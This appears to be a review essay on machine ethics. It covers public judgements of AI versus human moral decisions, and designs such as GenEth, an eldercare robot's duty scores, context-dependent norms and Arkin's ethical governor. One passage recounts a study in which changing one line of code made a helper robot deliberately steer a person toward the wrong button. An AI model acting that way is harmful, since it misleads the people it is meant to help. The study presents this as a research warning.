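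*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 people. Participants approved less of a decision to withdraw life support when an AI doctor made it than when a human doctor did, and the gap remained when the AI only recommended the decision. The gap disappeared when the doctor kept life support going and in cases of active euthanasia, such as giving a lethal injection or removing a respirator because the patient demanded it. The gap came partly from a belief that the AI was less competent and partly from the difficulty of explaining its decisions.

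The AI doctor had the same job throughout, but people's standards for it were closer to those for humans in some cases than in others. A model specific to medical machines would need to account for these differences, and so would a general model. Laakasuo and colleagues also review earlier work on patients who refuse medication, in which people accepted a robot's decision more readily if it respected the patient's will. This finding is useful to designers of care robots, though most people would presumably want a human nurse to respect the patient's will too.

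In rescue scenarios, people seem to care about who caused the accident as well as how many are saved. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people, in which a robot or a human had to choose whom to save and could not avoid the choice by doing nothing. Participants thought better of a robot that saved one innocent victim than of one that saved two people who had caused the accident. A web survey of about 19,000 people produced the same result. A designer who had read only the mining studies might have programmed a rescue robot to save the larger group regardless of fault, which the public would have disliked.

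The studies of cars, doctors and rescues compare a machine with a human within one dilemma, so they cannot show whether a robot's job changes what people expect of it. Researchers could test this by describing the woman on the corridor floor and telling some participants that the passing robot is a care robot and others that it is an equally capable delivery robot. They would then ask whether the robot may drive on. If people excused only the delivery robot, that would support the argument from roles.

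### Replications in other countries and in the laboratory

Starr and colleagues report that Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found the same pattern of blame in Japan in 2021, while Zhang and colleagues cite that study as finding no effect on judgements of wrongness. Both descriptions can be right, and together they match what Malle and Scheutz had found in the United States.

Zhang and colleagues got a different result in China. They told 195 undergraduates about a railway worker or an "artificial intelligence program" at a switch. The students blamed the AI more than the worker (44 against 32 on a hundred-point scale), and it made no difference whether the AI had diverted the trolley. Another 194 students read the footbridge version, where the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing someone into its path. They blamed the agent more for pushing than for not pushing (53 against 38), whether it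 was human or artificial.

A third group of 236 students read both stories. The extra blame for the AI at the switch was no longer reliable, but the students now found its conduct less permissible. These results might differ from the American ones because of culture, the change from a repair robot to a computer program, or the students' age. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), people in the United States, Japan and Germany judged a human or an AI pilot. They were surprisingly willing to hold the AI morally responsible, even though the researchers had tried to separate moral responsibility from merely causing harm.

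People may also judge a robot they meet differently from one they read about. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) found in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* that people in a laboratory wanted neither to blame nor to punish a robot, while people online were more inclined to punish. Designers should therefore be careful with the online studies, because robots' owners and neighbours will judge real machines.

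Malle, Scheutz and colleagues returned to the trolley dilemma in a 2025 paper. Bonnefon (2025), in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI*, counts more than 20 studies across that paper and the euthanasia paper, which he takes as a sign of how much work a satisfying theory will need. The broad finding from 2015 that people sometimes judge a machine and a human differently for the same act still holds. Nobody can yet reliably predict when the judgments will differ or in which direction, and the evidence that a robot's appearance determines this is much weaker.

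### Should designers follow these expectations?

A difference in blame may reflect what people think a machine can do. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 experiments in which people judged machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. In the paper's own experiment, people judged machines more like humans if they thought the machines were better able to plan and act. If these beliefs cause the difference in blame, a moral code based on that difference would need revising whenever robots improved or people learned more about them.

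Bonnefon describes a study by Arnestad and colleagues of crashes involving self-driving cars with a manual mode. People blamed the machine less when a human could in principle take over, even if nobody could have done so in time. A manufacturer could exploit this by fitting a steering wheel that is useless in an emergency.

Familiarity might also weaken the differences. Malle and Scheutz expected people's responses to change as robots became part of ordinary life, but there is little evidence yet on how fast. More than half the participants in each of Dong and colleagues' experiments said they had experience of fully self-driving vehicles, and they still rated the AI driver lower than the human. However, the experiments measured participants' ratings only once, so we cannot tell from them whether the same people had previously been more critical.

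"Expect" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either predict or demand. Bonnefon reports that Myers and Everett found people reluctant to take moral advice from machines because they expected the machines to be utilitarian. These people predicted utilitarian conduct and disliked it. If an engineer mistook their prediction for a demand and built a utilitarian adviser, they would be reluctant to take its advice.

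There is still a good case for consulting the public. Somebody has to decide how to weigh a machine's principles when they conflict, and Bonnefon argues that researchers should find out what people want in those cases. Scheutz and Malle also hoped that their results would inform the moral and legal requirements for robots. Engineers who ignore the public still put somebody's values into the machine. Purcell and colleagues, whose work Bonnefon summarises, found that people who build AI tend to differ from the general population in the moral values they favour for machines, and linked this to the builders' lack of demographic diversity.

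The case against following public opinion is strongest where lives are at stake. Edmond Awad worked on the Moral Machine, a large online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. At a seminar reported by Knight Science Journalism (2018), he said that people in every country preferred to spare the young over the old, though this preference was weaker in Eastern countries. He also said that people in countries with a stronger rule of law were more likely to spare pedestrians who obeyed the law. Yet Awad did not think anyone should program these choices into cars. A majority's preference for younger lives doesn't give a manufacturer the right to act on it, and a car whose choice of victims depended on the country would be hard to defend to their families.

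People can also want incompatible things. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Bonnefon's group that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted others to buy them, but preferred cars for themselves that protected passengers at all costs. A designer cannot satisfy both wishes with one car, and selling a separate "protective" model to those who could afford it would shift the danger to everyone else.

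Deferring to what people want makes more sense for matters of convention, such as whether a care robot should knock before entering. But most of the experiments concern deaths, where people's preferences do least to determine what a robot should do.

Designers can sometimes change what people expect of a robot instead of changing its moral code. Malle and Scheutz warn that people may credit a robot that looks human with moral abilities it lacks, with serious consequences when they rely on it. A maker whose robot cannot recognise an injured person could give it a less humanlike body and a clear notice of what it can do. That would correct people's mistaken predictions about what the robot will do, but if those who share the pavement with it think such a robot ought to stop and help, the maker still owes them a reason why it doesn't.

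## How is a moral code built for one kind of robot, and how well does it work?

Researchers have designed moral codes for vacuum cleaners, care robots, cars and military robots, and a few of these codes have run on real machines. Most of the designs are from before 2020 and look simple now. Their simplicity makes them useful to study, because readers can work through them by hand and see which moral judgements the designer made and which steps the machine carries out itself.

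### A vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds

An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner sucks up spiders and beetles along with the crumbs. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes a design for one that spares ladybirds and other harmless insects. Its moral code is a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. While cleaning, the robot checks whether something is in its path. If the thing is an animal, the robot checks its size. A cat is too big for the nozzle to harm, but the robot stops for a ladybird and, if necessary, tells its user. The tree has other branches for objects that are not alive.

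Bendel added numbered notes to the tree to give the reasons for each branch. Some reasons are moral, and others concern cost or safe operation. A manufacturer could print the notes in the manual so that buyers would know what moral assumptions were built into the robot.

The tree is short, but to follow it the robot must be able to tell a ladybird from everything else on the floor. Bendel proposed a colour sensor to pick out red or yellow, a program to measure the size and spacing of the spots, and image recognition as a final check, because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots. Most of the engineering would go into recognising ladybirds, and very little into the moral rule.

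Bendel admitted that the moral assumptions were crude and did not expect everyone to share them. Some people buy a vacuum cleaner partly to get rid of spiders, and a manufacturer could sell them a model that does so. Some critics say that moral machines need an ethics that the whole world accepts. Bendel replied that a robot in a private home only has to do what its owner would do. That is convincing for matters of taste, but it fits awkwardly with the reason for building LADYBIRD. If it is wrong to kill a ladybird needlessly, it is just as wrong in the home of someone who bought a different model.

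Bendel expected the approach to apply to lawnmowers and cars too. Some of it would, since a mower also has to detect small animals and tell them apart. But a car can brake for a hedgehog only if the traffic allows, so its decision tree needs branches about the vehicles behind it, which a vacuum cleaner's doesn't. LADYBIRD was still a design in 2017, when Bendel proposed that students build a prototype, and the paper contains no test results.

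### A care robot that learns its owner's values

Caring for people is harder than sparing insects, partly because people have their own views about how they want to be treated. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, planned a code that would take these views into account. The code starts from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities that people need for well-being, such as bodily health and the ability to form their own idea of a good life. The list is fixed, but each user decides how much the values on it count.

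Researchers would begin by interviewing older people about what matters to them in care. They would discuss the answers with ethicists in focus groups, because some old people feel useless and have come to believe they deserve very little. Next, they would write scenarios in which values conflict. One might involve a robot constantly sending medical readings to a hospital, which protects the user's health but takes away some of their privacy. Programmers would then turn the scenarios into algorithms.

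The last step would take place in the owner's home, where the robot would present the scenarios, ask the owner to choose between the options, and build a profile of how that person ranks the values. If an owner ranked autonomy high and did not worry much about accidents, the robot would interrupt less often when that person sat still for a long time. Owners could keep rating the robot's decisions afterward, and the robot would adjust the profile.

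A code for one kind of robot therefore doesn't have to treat all users alike. This partly answers the particularist's complaint that any rule for care robots will help most residents and wrong a few. However, Misselhorn achieved this flexibility by narrowing the robot's job. The module is for people who live at home, are physically frail and can still make basic decisions about their lives. Misselhorn did not intend it for care homes, so it would not suit the robot in the corridor, and even "care robot" is too broad a kind for this code. Misselhorn also warned against transferring it to self-driving cars.

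Misselhorn described the module but did not build it. Anyone building a prototype would have to show that the choices people make at a keyboard predict what they want from the robot after they fall at night.

### How GenEth turns verdicts into a principle

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), by a computer scientist and a philosopher, takes its moral content from ethicists instead of users. Its program, GenEth, helps ethicists turn their verdicts on particular cases into a principle that a machine can apply. Like Ross, Anderson and Anderson assume several duties that can outweigh one another, but GenEth adds a way to work out which duty takes priority.

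It uses five concepts, each of which builds on the one before:

- A **feature** is anything ethically relevant about an action, such as harm or respect for autonomy. An integer shows how far the feature is present (positive) or absent (negative).
- A **duty** is an obligation to maximise or minimise a feature. Its integer shows how far an action satisfies the duty (positive) or violates it (negative).
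- An **action** is a tuple, or ordered list, of these integers, with one for each duty.
- A **case** compares two actions. GenEth subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one.
- A **principle** is a set of alternative clauses, each of which sets lower bounds on the differences.

In symbols, action a₁ is preferable to action a₂ if

(Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

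where Δdᵢ is the score of a₁ on duty i minus the score of a₂, and vᵢ,ⱼ is the lowest difference on duty i that clause j allows. An action needs to satisfy only one clause, but it has to meet every bound in that clause.

GenEth finds the bounds by inductive logic programming, a type of machine learning that looks for logical rules that fit a set of examples. It starts with a principle so loose that every action counts as preferable to every other. For each verdict, it creates the opposite verdict by swapping the two actions, which reverses all the signs. It then raises the bounds until no opposite verdict satisfies any clause. If a correct verdict no longer satisfies any clause either, GenEth adds one that it does satisfy.

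GenEth starts with no list of duties. The ethicists supply them case by case, and the program alerts them when two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts. Either the ethicists made a mistake in one of the verdicts, or the cases differ in some way that the scores leave out, in which case the ethicists have to add a feature or use a wider range of scores.

### Six driving cases

Anderson and Anderson's main example is a car that has to decide whether to take control from a driver who is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something. The scores cover five duties, always listed in this order: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people.

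In Case 1, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object ahead. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The ethicists prefer leaving the driver alone, so subtracting the scores for taking control gives a difference of (0, 0, 2, 0, 0). The two actions differ only in autonomy, and from this case GenEth derives the principle that the preferable action must score no more than 1 lower on autonomy than the alternative.

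Case 2 breaks that principle. The driver is weaving in and out of the lane on an empty road, and the ethicists want the car to take over even though this costs 2 points of autonomy. GenEth responds by adding a clause about staying in lane, and tightens the original clause so that it no longer excuses weaving. Case 3 fits the revised principle without any change, and the later cases add further clauses. After all six, one action is preferable to another if it satisfies any of these:

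1. **Lane clause:** it scores at least 1 higher on staying in lane.
2. **Collision clause:** it scores at least 1 higher on preventing collisions.
3. **Harm clause:** it scores at least 1 higher on preventing imminent harm.
4. **Speed clause:** it scores at least 1 higher on keeping to the speed limit, and no more than 1 lower on preventing harm.
5. **Autonomy clause:** it scores no more than 1 lower on staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm.

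| Case | Preferred action | Difference | Clause satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane | Leave the driver alone | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | Autonomy |
| 2. Driver weaves in and out of lane, nothing ahead | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) | Lane |
| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver alone | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) | Harm |
| 4. Driver starts to brake for a hay bale, with a vehicle close behind | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) | Collision, harm |
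| 5. Driver goes far over the limit for no apparent reason | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) | Speed |
| 6. Driver has not begun to brake for a person ahead | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) | Harm |

Anderson and Anderson assign Case 1 to the speed clause and Case 5 to the autonomy clause, which is the wrong way round. Case 1 involves no difference in speed, and the autonomy score in Case 5 is too low for the autonomy clause. The principle is still sound for these cases, since all six verdicts satisfy a clause and none of the opposite verdicts does. Case 3 shows why the speed clause needs its second half. Taking over from the driver on the way to hospital would improve the speed score by 2 but lower the harm score by 2, so the clause doesn't apply.

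The principle can still fail in new cases. Suppose a driver crosses the line to avoid a child, and the car could take control and steer back into its lane. Let taking control score 1 on staying in lane and −1 on preventing harm, and let leaving the driver alone score the reverse. Taking control then satisfies the lane clause, and leaving the driver alone satisfies the harm clause. Each action counts as preferable to the other, so the principle provides no basis for choosing the one that spares the child. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything a driving system should do, and that more cases would refine the principle. If someone thought of this case and added it, GenEth would have to tighten the lane clause.

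The car must also recognise which case it is in. In Case 3 it infers the emergency from the driver's choice of a hospital as the destination. It could not distinguish this driver from a surgeon late for work. This is an example of Miller's worry about sensors that detect only a substitute for what matters morally.

### The test with five ethicists

Anderson and Anderson used GenEth to produce principles for four domains: reminding patients to take medication, deciding whether to question a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They then ran what they called an Ethical Turing Test, in which five ethicists answered multiple-choice questions about dilemmas, and counted how often the ethicists' answers matched the system's. The moral Turing test, by contrast, asks judges to tell a machine from a person. The paper's wording suggests 28 questions in each domain,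 but the five ethicists gave 140 answers in total, so there must have been 28 questions in all.

The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of the 140 answers, or 88 per cent. This probably overstates how well the principles handle new cases. About 60 per cent of the questions were training cases, which the principles fit by design. In the driving domain, six of the eight questions were the cases in the table. One of the ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. Without that person's answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent.

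That is still a respectable result. The other four ethicists disagreed with the system on between three and seven questions each, and there was no question on which most of the five disagreed with it. But the test covered only part of what a robot has to do. The ethicists read descriptions that already contained the relevant facts, which a robot must get from its sensors.

The ethicists disagreed most about whether to question a patient's refusal of treatment. Anderson and Anderson accept that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree, and thought a machine was less likely to work in this domain anyway. They expect more agreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another. But this domain overlaps with medication reminders, where the ethicists disagreed less, because a patient who won't take a pill is also refusing treatment.

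GenEth's method is general, but each principle it produces applies to one domain. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) call the approach domain-independent and deliberately leave the features, degrees and duties unspecified so that each domain can have its own.

### An eldercare robot that runs on a principle

Anderson and Anderson had already tried the approach on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. An overseer told the robot when a patient should take a medicine, how much harm missing it could do, and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The robot raised or lowered its duty scores as time passed. If a patient was late taking a painkiller, the robot might therefore only give a reminder at first, then call a nurse later.

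Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, applied the approach to eldercare in both a simulated and a physical robot. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, list the parts of such a robot's code. It has ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery", "refused medication" and "persistent immobility", and six actions: charging, reminding, engaging the patient, warning, notifying an overseer and looking for a task. Each action gets a score on seven duties, and the principle that compares the actions has ten clauses.

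The robot first turns its sensor readings into the ten perceptions. A decision tree, which the team derived from the project ethicist's examples, converts these into a table of duty scores for every action. The robot then uses the principle to rank the actions and carries out the top one. In an example from *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017), reminding the patient ranks first because it is the only action that keeps the robot's commitments.

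Liao and colleagues work through the case of a patient who has heard the reminder and refused. The table lists the actions in the order the robot ranks them, with their scores on five duties. Every action scores 0 on the other two duties, avoiding a lack of interaction and preventing persistent immobility.

| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
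| Warn the patient | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify an overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind again | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Warning means telling the patient that the robot will notify an overseer if the refusal continues. The robot chooses warning over looking for a task under a clause that applies when an action is at least 1 point better at preventing harm, no more than 2 points worse at doing good, and within bounds on two other duties. Warning and notifying differ only in their effect on the patient's autonomy, which warning harms less, so the robot warns first.

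This clause closely resembles the harm clause in the driving principle. Preventing harm and respecting autonomy are the only duties that clearly appear in both codes, and in both, one extra point for preventing harm can outweigh any loss of autonomy. The same team built both codes with the same scoring scheme, so the match is only weak evidence that different domains share a moral core. But it suggests that a company with separate codes for its robots may be paying ethicists to reach the same conclusion twice.

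The code's main limitation is how little it can represent. Ten yes-or-no perceptions allow at most 1,024 situations, many of which could never occur. If this robot found the woman on the corridor floor, it could register that she had not moved for some time. It would try to engage her, then warn her if she didn't respond, and finally notify an overseer. These steps are sensible and would eventually get her help. But the list has no perception for bleeding or a cry of pain, so the robot would take the same steps in the same order even if she had broken her hip.

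The perceptions can also be wrong. Liao and colleagues give the example of a robot that registers "low battery" and "fully charged" at the same time. The existing version treated all perceptions as facts and could not detect the contradiction, so they added rules for deciding which perception to reject.

Misselhorn objects to the Andersons' approach on moral grounds. An earlier version had only three duties, to respect autonomy, do good and avoid harm, which Misselhorn thought too coarse for care work. The later list of seven still leaves out privacy and dignity. Misselhorn also doubts that ethicists have expertise that entitles them to decide for everyone else, and points out that the robot cannot respond to the values of the individual patient. One resident might be glad that the robot tells a nurse about a missed pill, while another might find it humiliating, but notifying the nurse scores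 −2 on autonomy for both.

The two approaches are easier to combine than this dispute suggests. Ethicists could set rules that no user's profile can override, such as always getting help for someone who is unconscious, and residents could adjust the scores within those rules.

### Do narrow codes count as moral?

Some critics think none of these systems deserves to be called moral. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, reviewed the ethical robots that researchers had built or simulated and found that they worked only in narrow domains. A robot built by Winfield and colleagues stopped other robots, which stood in for humans, from falling into a hole, but it sometimes dithered when two headed for the hole at once. Ron Arkin's "ethical governor" for military robots, which blocks any proposed action that breaks the laws of war or the rules of engagement, had run only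 in simulation.

Even when a robot's code is based on existing law, as the governor's is, the designer still has to interpret that law. Sharkey reports an objection by Matthias, who cites a rule of engagement from Kosovo that allowed soldiers to open fire on someone about to endanger life if there was no other way to stop that person. To apply the rule, a robot would have to judge what the person intended to do.

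Sharkey proposes plainer names for these systems, describing Winfield's robot in terms of safety, the governor as a military adviser, and the Andersons' robots as giving reminders to patients. Sharkey worries that people who hear a machine described as ethical will credit it with understanding it doesn't have and hand over decisions they should make themselves. Sharkey thinks moral competence matters in ambiguous situations where somebody has to work out what is going on between people. Sharkey would keep robots out of roles that involve such situations, including caring for older people and perhaps even tending bar. If designers followed this advice, type-specific moral codes would have few uses.

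*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) argues that such machines need only be safe, and also calls for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics. One of its examples is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack. Corti has no moral role, because the human operator makes the decisions. Lawnmowers can injure people, and manufacturers dealt with that by fitting guards over the blades.

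In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Fabio Fossa replies that designers can't always choose whether a machine has a moral role. If a task requires moral judgement when a person does it, a machine that does the task unsupervised takes over that judgement. Corti avoids this only because an operator is listening. A care robot alone with a patient at night has no operator, so if the patient refuses a pill, the robot has to decide what to do, and doing nothing is one of the options.

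In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan separate whether a machine is moral from how many situations it can handle. They divide Moor's explicit ethical agents into domain-specific and general-purpose ones, with many cases in between. They expect the first ones built to be domain-specific, like today's separate robots for mowing the lawn and vacuuming the floor. On this account, the eldercare robot's code can be moral even though the robot handles a narrow range of situations, just as a nurse who dealt only with medication would still make moral decisions.

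Formosa and Ryan also argue that safety is sometimes not enough. A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it also won't try to rescue someone who has fallen in. A robot that hands out scarce medicine has to decide whose safety comes first. Like Misselhorn, they add that safety can conflict with autonomy, as when a patient refuses medication. They think a machine may need a moral code in such cases if leaving the decision to a human is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. They agree with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that a toaster only has to be safe.

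The scores for the refused pill support Formosa and Ryan on this point. Warning and notifying both score 1 on preventing harm, so a robot that judged actions only by harm prevention would have no reason to speak to the patient before reporting them. The eldercare robot warns first because its code also counts autonomy. That is a moral reason by any ordinary standard, even if the robot doesn't understand autonomy.

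Sharkey is nevertheless right about competence. The project's ethicist supplied the examples behind the scores, including the judgement that reporting a patient violates autonomy more than warning does. The robot looks up the scores and sorts them. It could not recognise a patient for whom a report would be disastrous, or revise a score after seeing the effect. The robot therefore has a moral code, but it would be an overstatement to call it a moral agent. Selling it as one would encourage the kind of trust that worries Sharkey.

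Sharkey's doubts in 2017 were also based on robots' inability to understand social situations, but the technology has since improved. Leibo and colleagues noted that a language model already has much of the common sense that designers once expected to write out by hand. A care robot with such a model could probably tell a woman in pain from one doing her exercises, which a robot relying on the ten perceptions cannot do. Its designers would still have to decide how long it should respect the woman's wish that nobody be told about her pain.

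## How can one moral model be adjusted to different robots and settings?

A team that uses GenEth for a second kind of robot can reuse the method but has to start again with new cases. Other researchers have tried to reuse some of the moral content as well. In their designs, engineers state most of this content explicitly, so it is fairly easy to see what stays the same from robot to robot and what changes.

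| Design | What stays fixed | What changes with the robot or setting |
|---|---|---|
| Norms with context conditions | The list of norms | Which norms apply |
| Ethical layer | The rule for scoring outcomes, at least in part | The available actions and the simulation of their results |
| Ethical governor | The checking procedure and the format of the rules | The rules, and what the robot does when they come into play |
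| Stored ethical theories | The format and the theories on offer | The theory the deployer picks, and on whose behalf the robot reasons |

### Norms with a context attached

Scheutz and Arnold (2016), in *Feats without Heroes*, put the context inside the norm. Their norms have roughly this form:

C → (¬){O, P}{α, σ}

C is a context, O means "obligatory", P means "permitted" and ¬ means "not". The verdict applies to either an action, α, or a state of affairs, σ, that the robot should bring about or maintain. So a context implies that some action or state is, or is not, obligatory or permitted.

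One of their cases is set in a care home. A resident is writhing in pain and asks the robot for a painkiller a few hours before the next dose is due. The robot has clear instructions not to give medication without a doctor's direct consent. The doctor has left because of a family emergency and will be back in two hours. She has told the robot that an early dose would not hurt the resident, but she has not authorised the robot or the nurse on duty to give one.

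Two norms apply. A robot in charge of a resident must keep that resident out of extreme distress, and it must not give medication without a doctor's consent. The first norm concerns a state and the second an action, so the robot can try to relieve the distress in other ways, such as comforting the resident or asking the nurse to telephone the doctor. The norms conflict only if nothing except the drug will help.

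Scheutz and Arnold think that relief from agony may then outweigh the rule about consent, but they accept that their notation does not settle which takes priority. The doctor's remark is evidence that the dose is safe, but it does not give the robot her authority. A robot that treated "this would do no harm" as consent could end up prescribing. The home's doctors and managers should decide the priority before the robot starts work.

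The robot now has a different job, and the table adds a third norm, based on Scheutz and Arnold's view that a robot should not ignore an obvious need in front of it.

| Norm | Care robot in charge of the resident | Delivery robot passing her door | Road-repair robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| In charge of a resident → obligatory to keep her out of extreme distress | Applies | Drops out | Drops out |
| No doctor's consent → not permitted to give medication | Applies | Applies, and matters if its parcel contains painkillers | Applies, but it has no medication to give |
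| Someone nearby in urgent need → obligatory to help or fetch help | Applies | Applies | Applies |

All three columns use the same norms. The duty of care doesn't apply to the delivery robot because the context for that duty is false in its case, but the robot still has to fetch someone.

A robot's body matters too, because it determines how the robot can fulfil a norm. In another of Scheutz and Arnold's cases, a child runs into the road after a ball and a car cannot stop in time. A human road worker who jumped in front of the car would be a hero. A robot has no fear of death and no family depending on it, so the same norm might require it to jump as a matter of course. The robot might even detach a limb and use it as a tool.

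### Finding out what the norms are

This notation is only a format, and someone has to supply the norms. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) proposes collecting them from the community where the robot will work. It counts something as a norm only if people demand it of one another and enough people follow it. Each norm has a force from −1 (strongest prohibition) through 0 (permission) to +1 (strongest prescription).

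The researchers tested two ways of collecting norms. In the first, 80 people looked at pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a boardroom, and had up to a minute per picture to type what one is "supposed to do here" (prescriptions) or "not allowed to do here" (prohibitions). The researchers then listed the ten most common answers of each type for each of eight scenes. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared for only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions.

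This suggests that prohibitions are better candidates for a shared core and that prescriptions belong in modules for particular settings. But the figures exaggerate how local norms are, because they only include norms that people thought of within a minute. Few people looking at a library would think to type "don't hit anyone". In the second test, 100 people saw a scene with a list of actions and judged whether each was a norm there. They recognised nearly all the prescriptions that belonged to the scene, but also accepted about half of those taken from other scenes.

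The collected norms and material from sources such as hospital manuals and interviews form a starting set. The robot then proposes plans in a text-based or virtual game, and people from the community correct it when it mistakes the context, misses a norm or gives one the wrong force. The robot could use these forces to settle conflicts like the one over the painkiller. If the community gave the ban on unauthorised medication a force of −0.9 and the duty to relieve distress a force of 0.7, the robot would keep to the ban and look for other ways to help. Malle and colleagues had not yet tested the full system in 2020.

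The robot also needs to activate the right norms at the right moment. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) describes two ways to do this. The robot can collect clues until one context seems likely, then activate all the norms for that context. Or each clue can activate its own norms, so that seeing somebody else's phone activates the norms about other people's property wherever the phone is. The second method seems better for a general model because it does not need a complete list of places.

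Robots could learn further norms from instructions, from how people behave, from who that behaviour helps or harms, and from approval and disapproval. Each source has gaps. Obeying a prohibition usually involves no visible action, and people don't get praised for following norms such as standing in line. A robot that watched a classroom without understanding roles might conclude that the teacher was breaking the pupils' norms. Malle, Bello and Scheutz therefore recommend giving a robot some norms in advance and letting it learn the rest.

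Malle argued in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) that teaching robots norms is manageable because their roles are limited. An eldercare robot, for example, need not know how to behave in a kindergarten. This limit is sensible, but a robot with only care-home norms has a code specific to its type, even though the format is general. For the model to be general, different robots would have to draw the norms they share from one list, so that correcting a norm for the care robot also corrected it for the delivery robot.

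*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) uses a similar format and lets people add norms in ordinary language. Each entry has a context, a behaviour and a verdict of obligatory, optional or impermissible, and the system records whose norm it is. If a user called Karli tells the system it may share her prescriptions with her husband, it stores that permission as hers and doesn't apply it to anyone else's prescriptions. This makes adjustment much easier for the people who live with a robot, who know their own wishes better than its programmers do.

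### A layer that simulates outcomes

An ethical layer leaves the robot's ordinary controller in place and checks its plans from outside. The robot that ran on Asimov's laws had one. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used a simpler version in a game with two small humanoid robots and two buttons, one right and one wrong. One robot played a human who did not know which button was right, and the other played a helper who did. About once a second, the helper's layer went through three steps:

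1. **Generation:** it listed five possible actions, which were to do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button.
2. **Prediction:** it inferred from the "human's" direction of movement which button she was heading for, then estimated where both robots would end up after each action.
3. **Evaluation:** it scored each predicted result and imposed the best action if the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2.

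The score for each robot was

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is its final distance from the wrong button. Ending up on that button scores about 0.08, and ending up a metre away scores almost 1. The helper counted only the human's score. When she headed for the wrong button, it waved its arms and pointed to the other one.

Vanderelst and Winfield then changed a single line of code. When the helper counted only its own score, it went to the right button itself and ignored the human. When it tried to minimize the human's score, it directed her to the wrong button. They presented this as a warning that anyone who can build an ethical robot can easily build a harmful one. The results are also good evidence that engineers can separate the moral scoring from the rest of the machine. However, they tested the three scoring rules on only one body, so they did not show whether the same rule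 works on different bodies.

A different body would need a different simulation, as with the robot that ran on Asimov's laws. A wheeled delivery robot has no arms, so it might play a message instead of pointing. The original simulation assumed that the human always follows the helper's pointing, but people might well ignore a recorded voice.

The rule that only the person's outcome counts could stay the same, but part of the scoring also has to change with the setting. Distance from a button measures a person's interests only in this game. In the retirement home's corridor, the designers would need to measure pain or danger instead.

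This design also leaves out moral considerations other than outcomes. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who thought the earlier robot could attend to only one kind of moral consideration, consequences. In the painkiller case, a robot with such a layer would predict that giving the drug early would reduce pain and do no harm, so it would probably hand over the dose. Its designers would have to add the rule about consent separately, or extend the simulation to cover what happens to a care home where robots overrule doctors.

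### An ethical governor for soldiers and patients

Arkin's ethical governor also works outside the controller, but it mainly checks actions against rules. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner's *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* describes it as a "bolt-on" component between a military robot's control system and the parts that carry out its commands. The governor turns sensor data into statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and compares them with lists of prohibitions and obligations. The robot may fire only if no prohibition forbids it and at least one obligation requires it. The governor then looks for the weapon and firing pattern that will achieve the military aim with the least harm to bystanders.

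Arkin and colleagues believed the design would also suit homes and hospitals. *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) adapts it for people with Parkinson's disease. The disease can leave patients with a blank expression, so caregivers find it hard to tell what they feel and may come to treat them with less respect. The robot would observe sessions between patients and caregivers and intervene if anyone's dignity was at risk.

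Shim and Arkin kept the governor's two stages, which first interpret the sensor data and then apply the rules. They also kept most of the rule format, including each rule's type, source and the logical condition that triggers it. They replaced the laws of war with rules based on clinical manuals. The military governor only had to permit or forbid firing, but a mediator needs several possible responses, so they added a field to each rule for the response it triggers.

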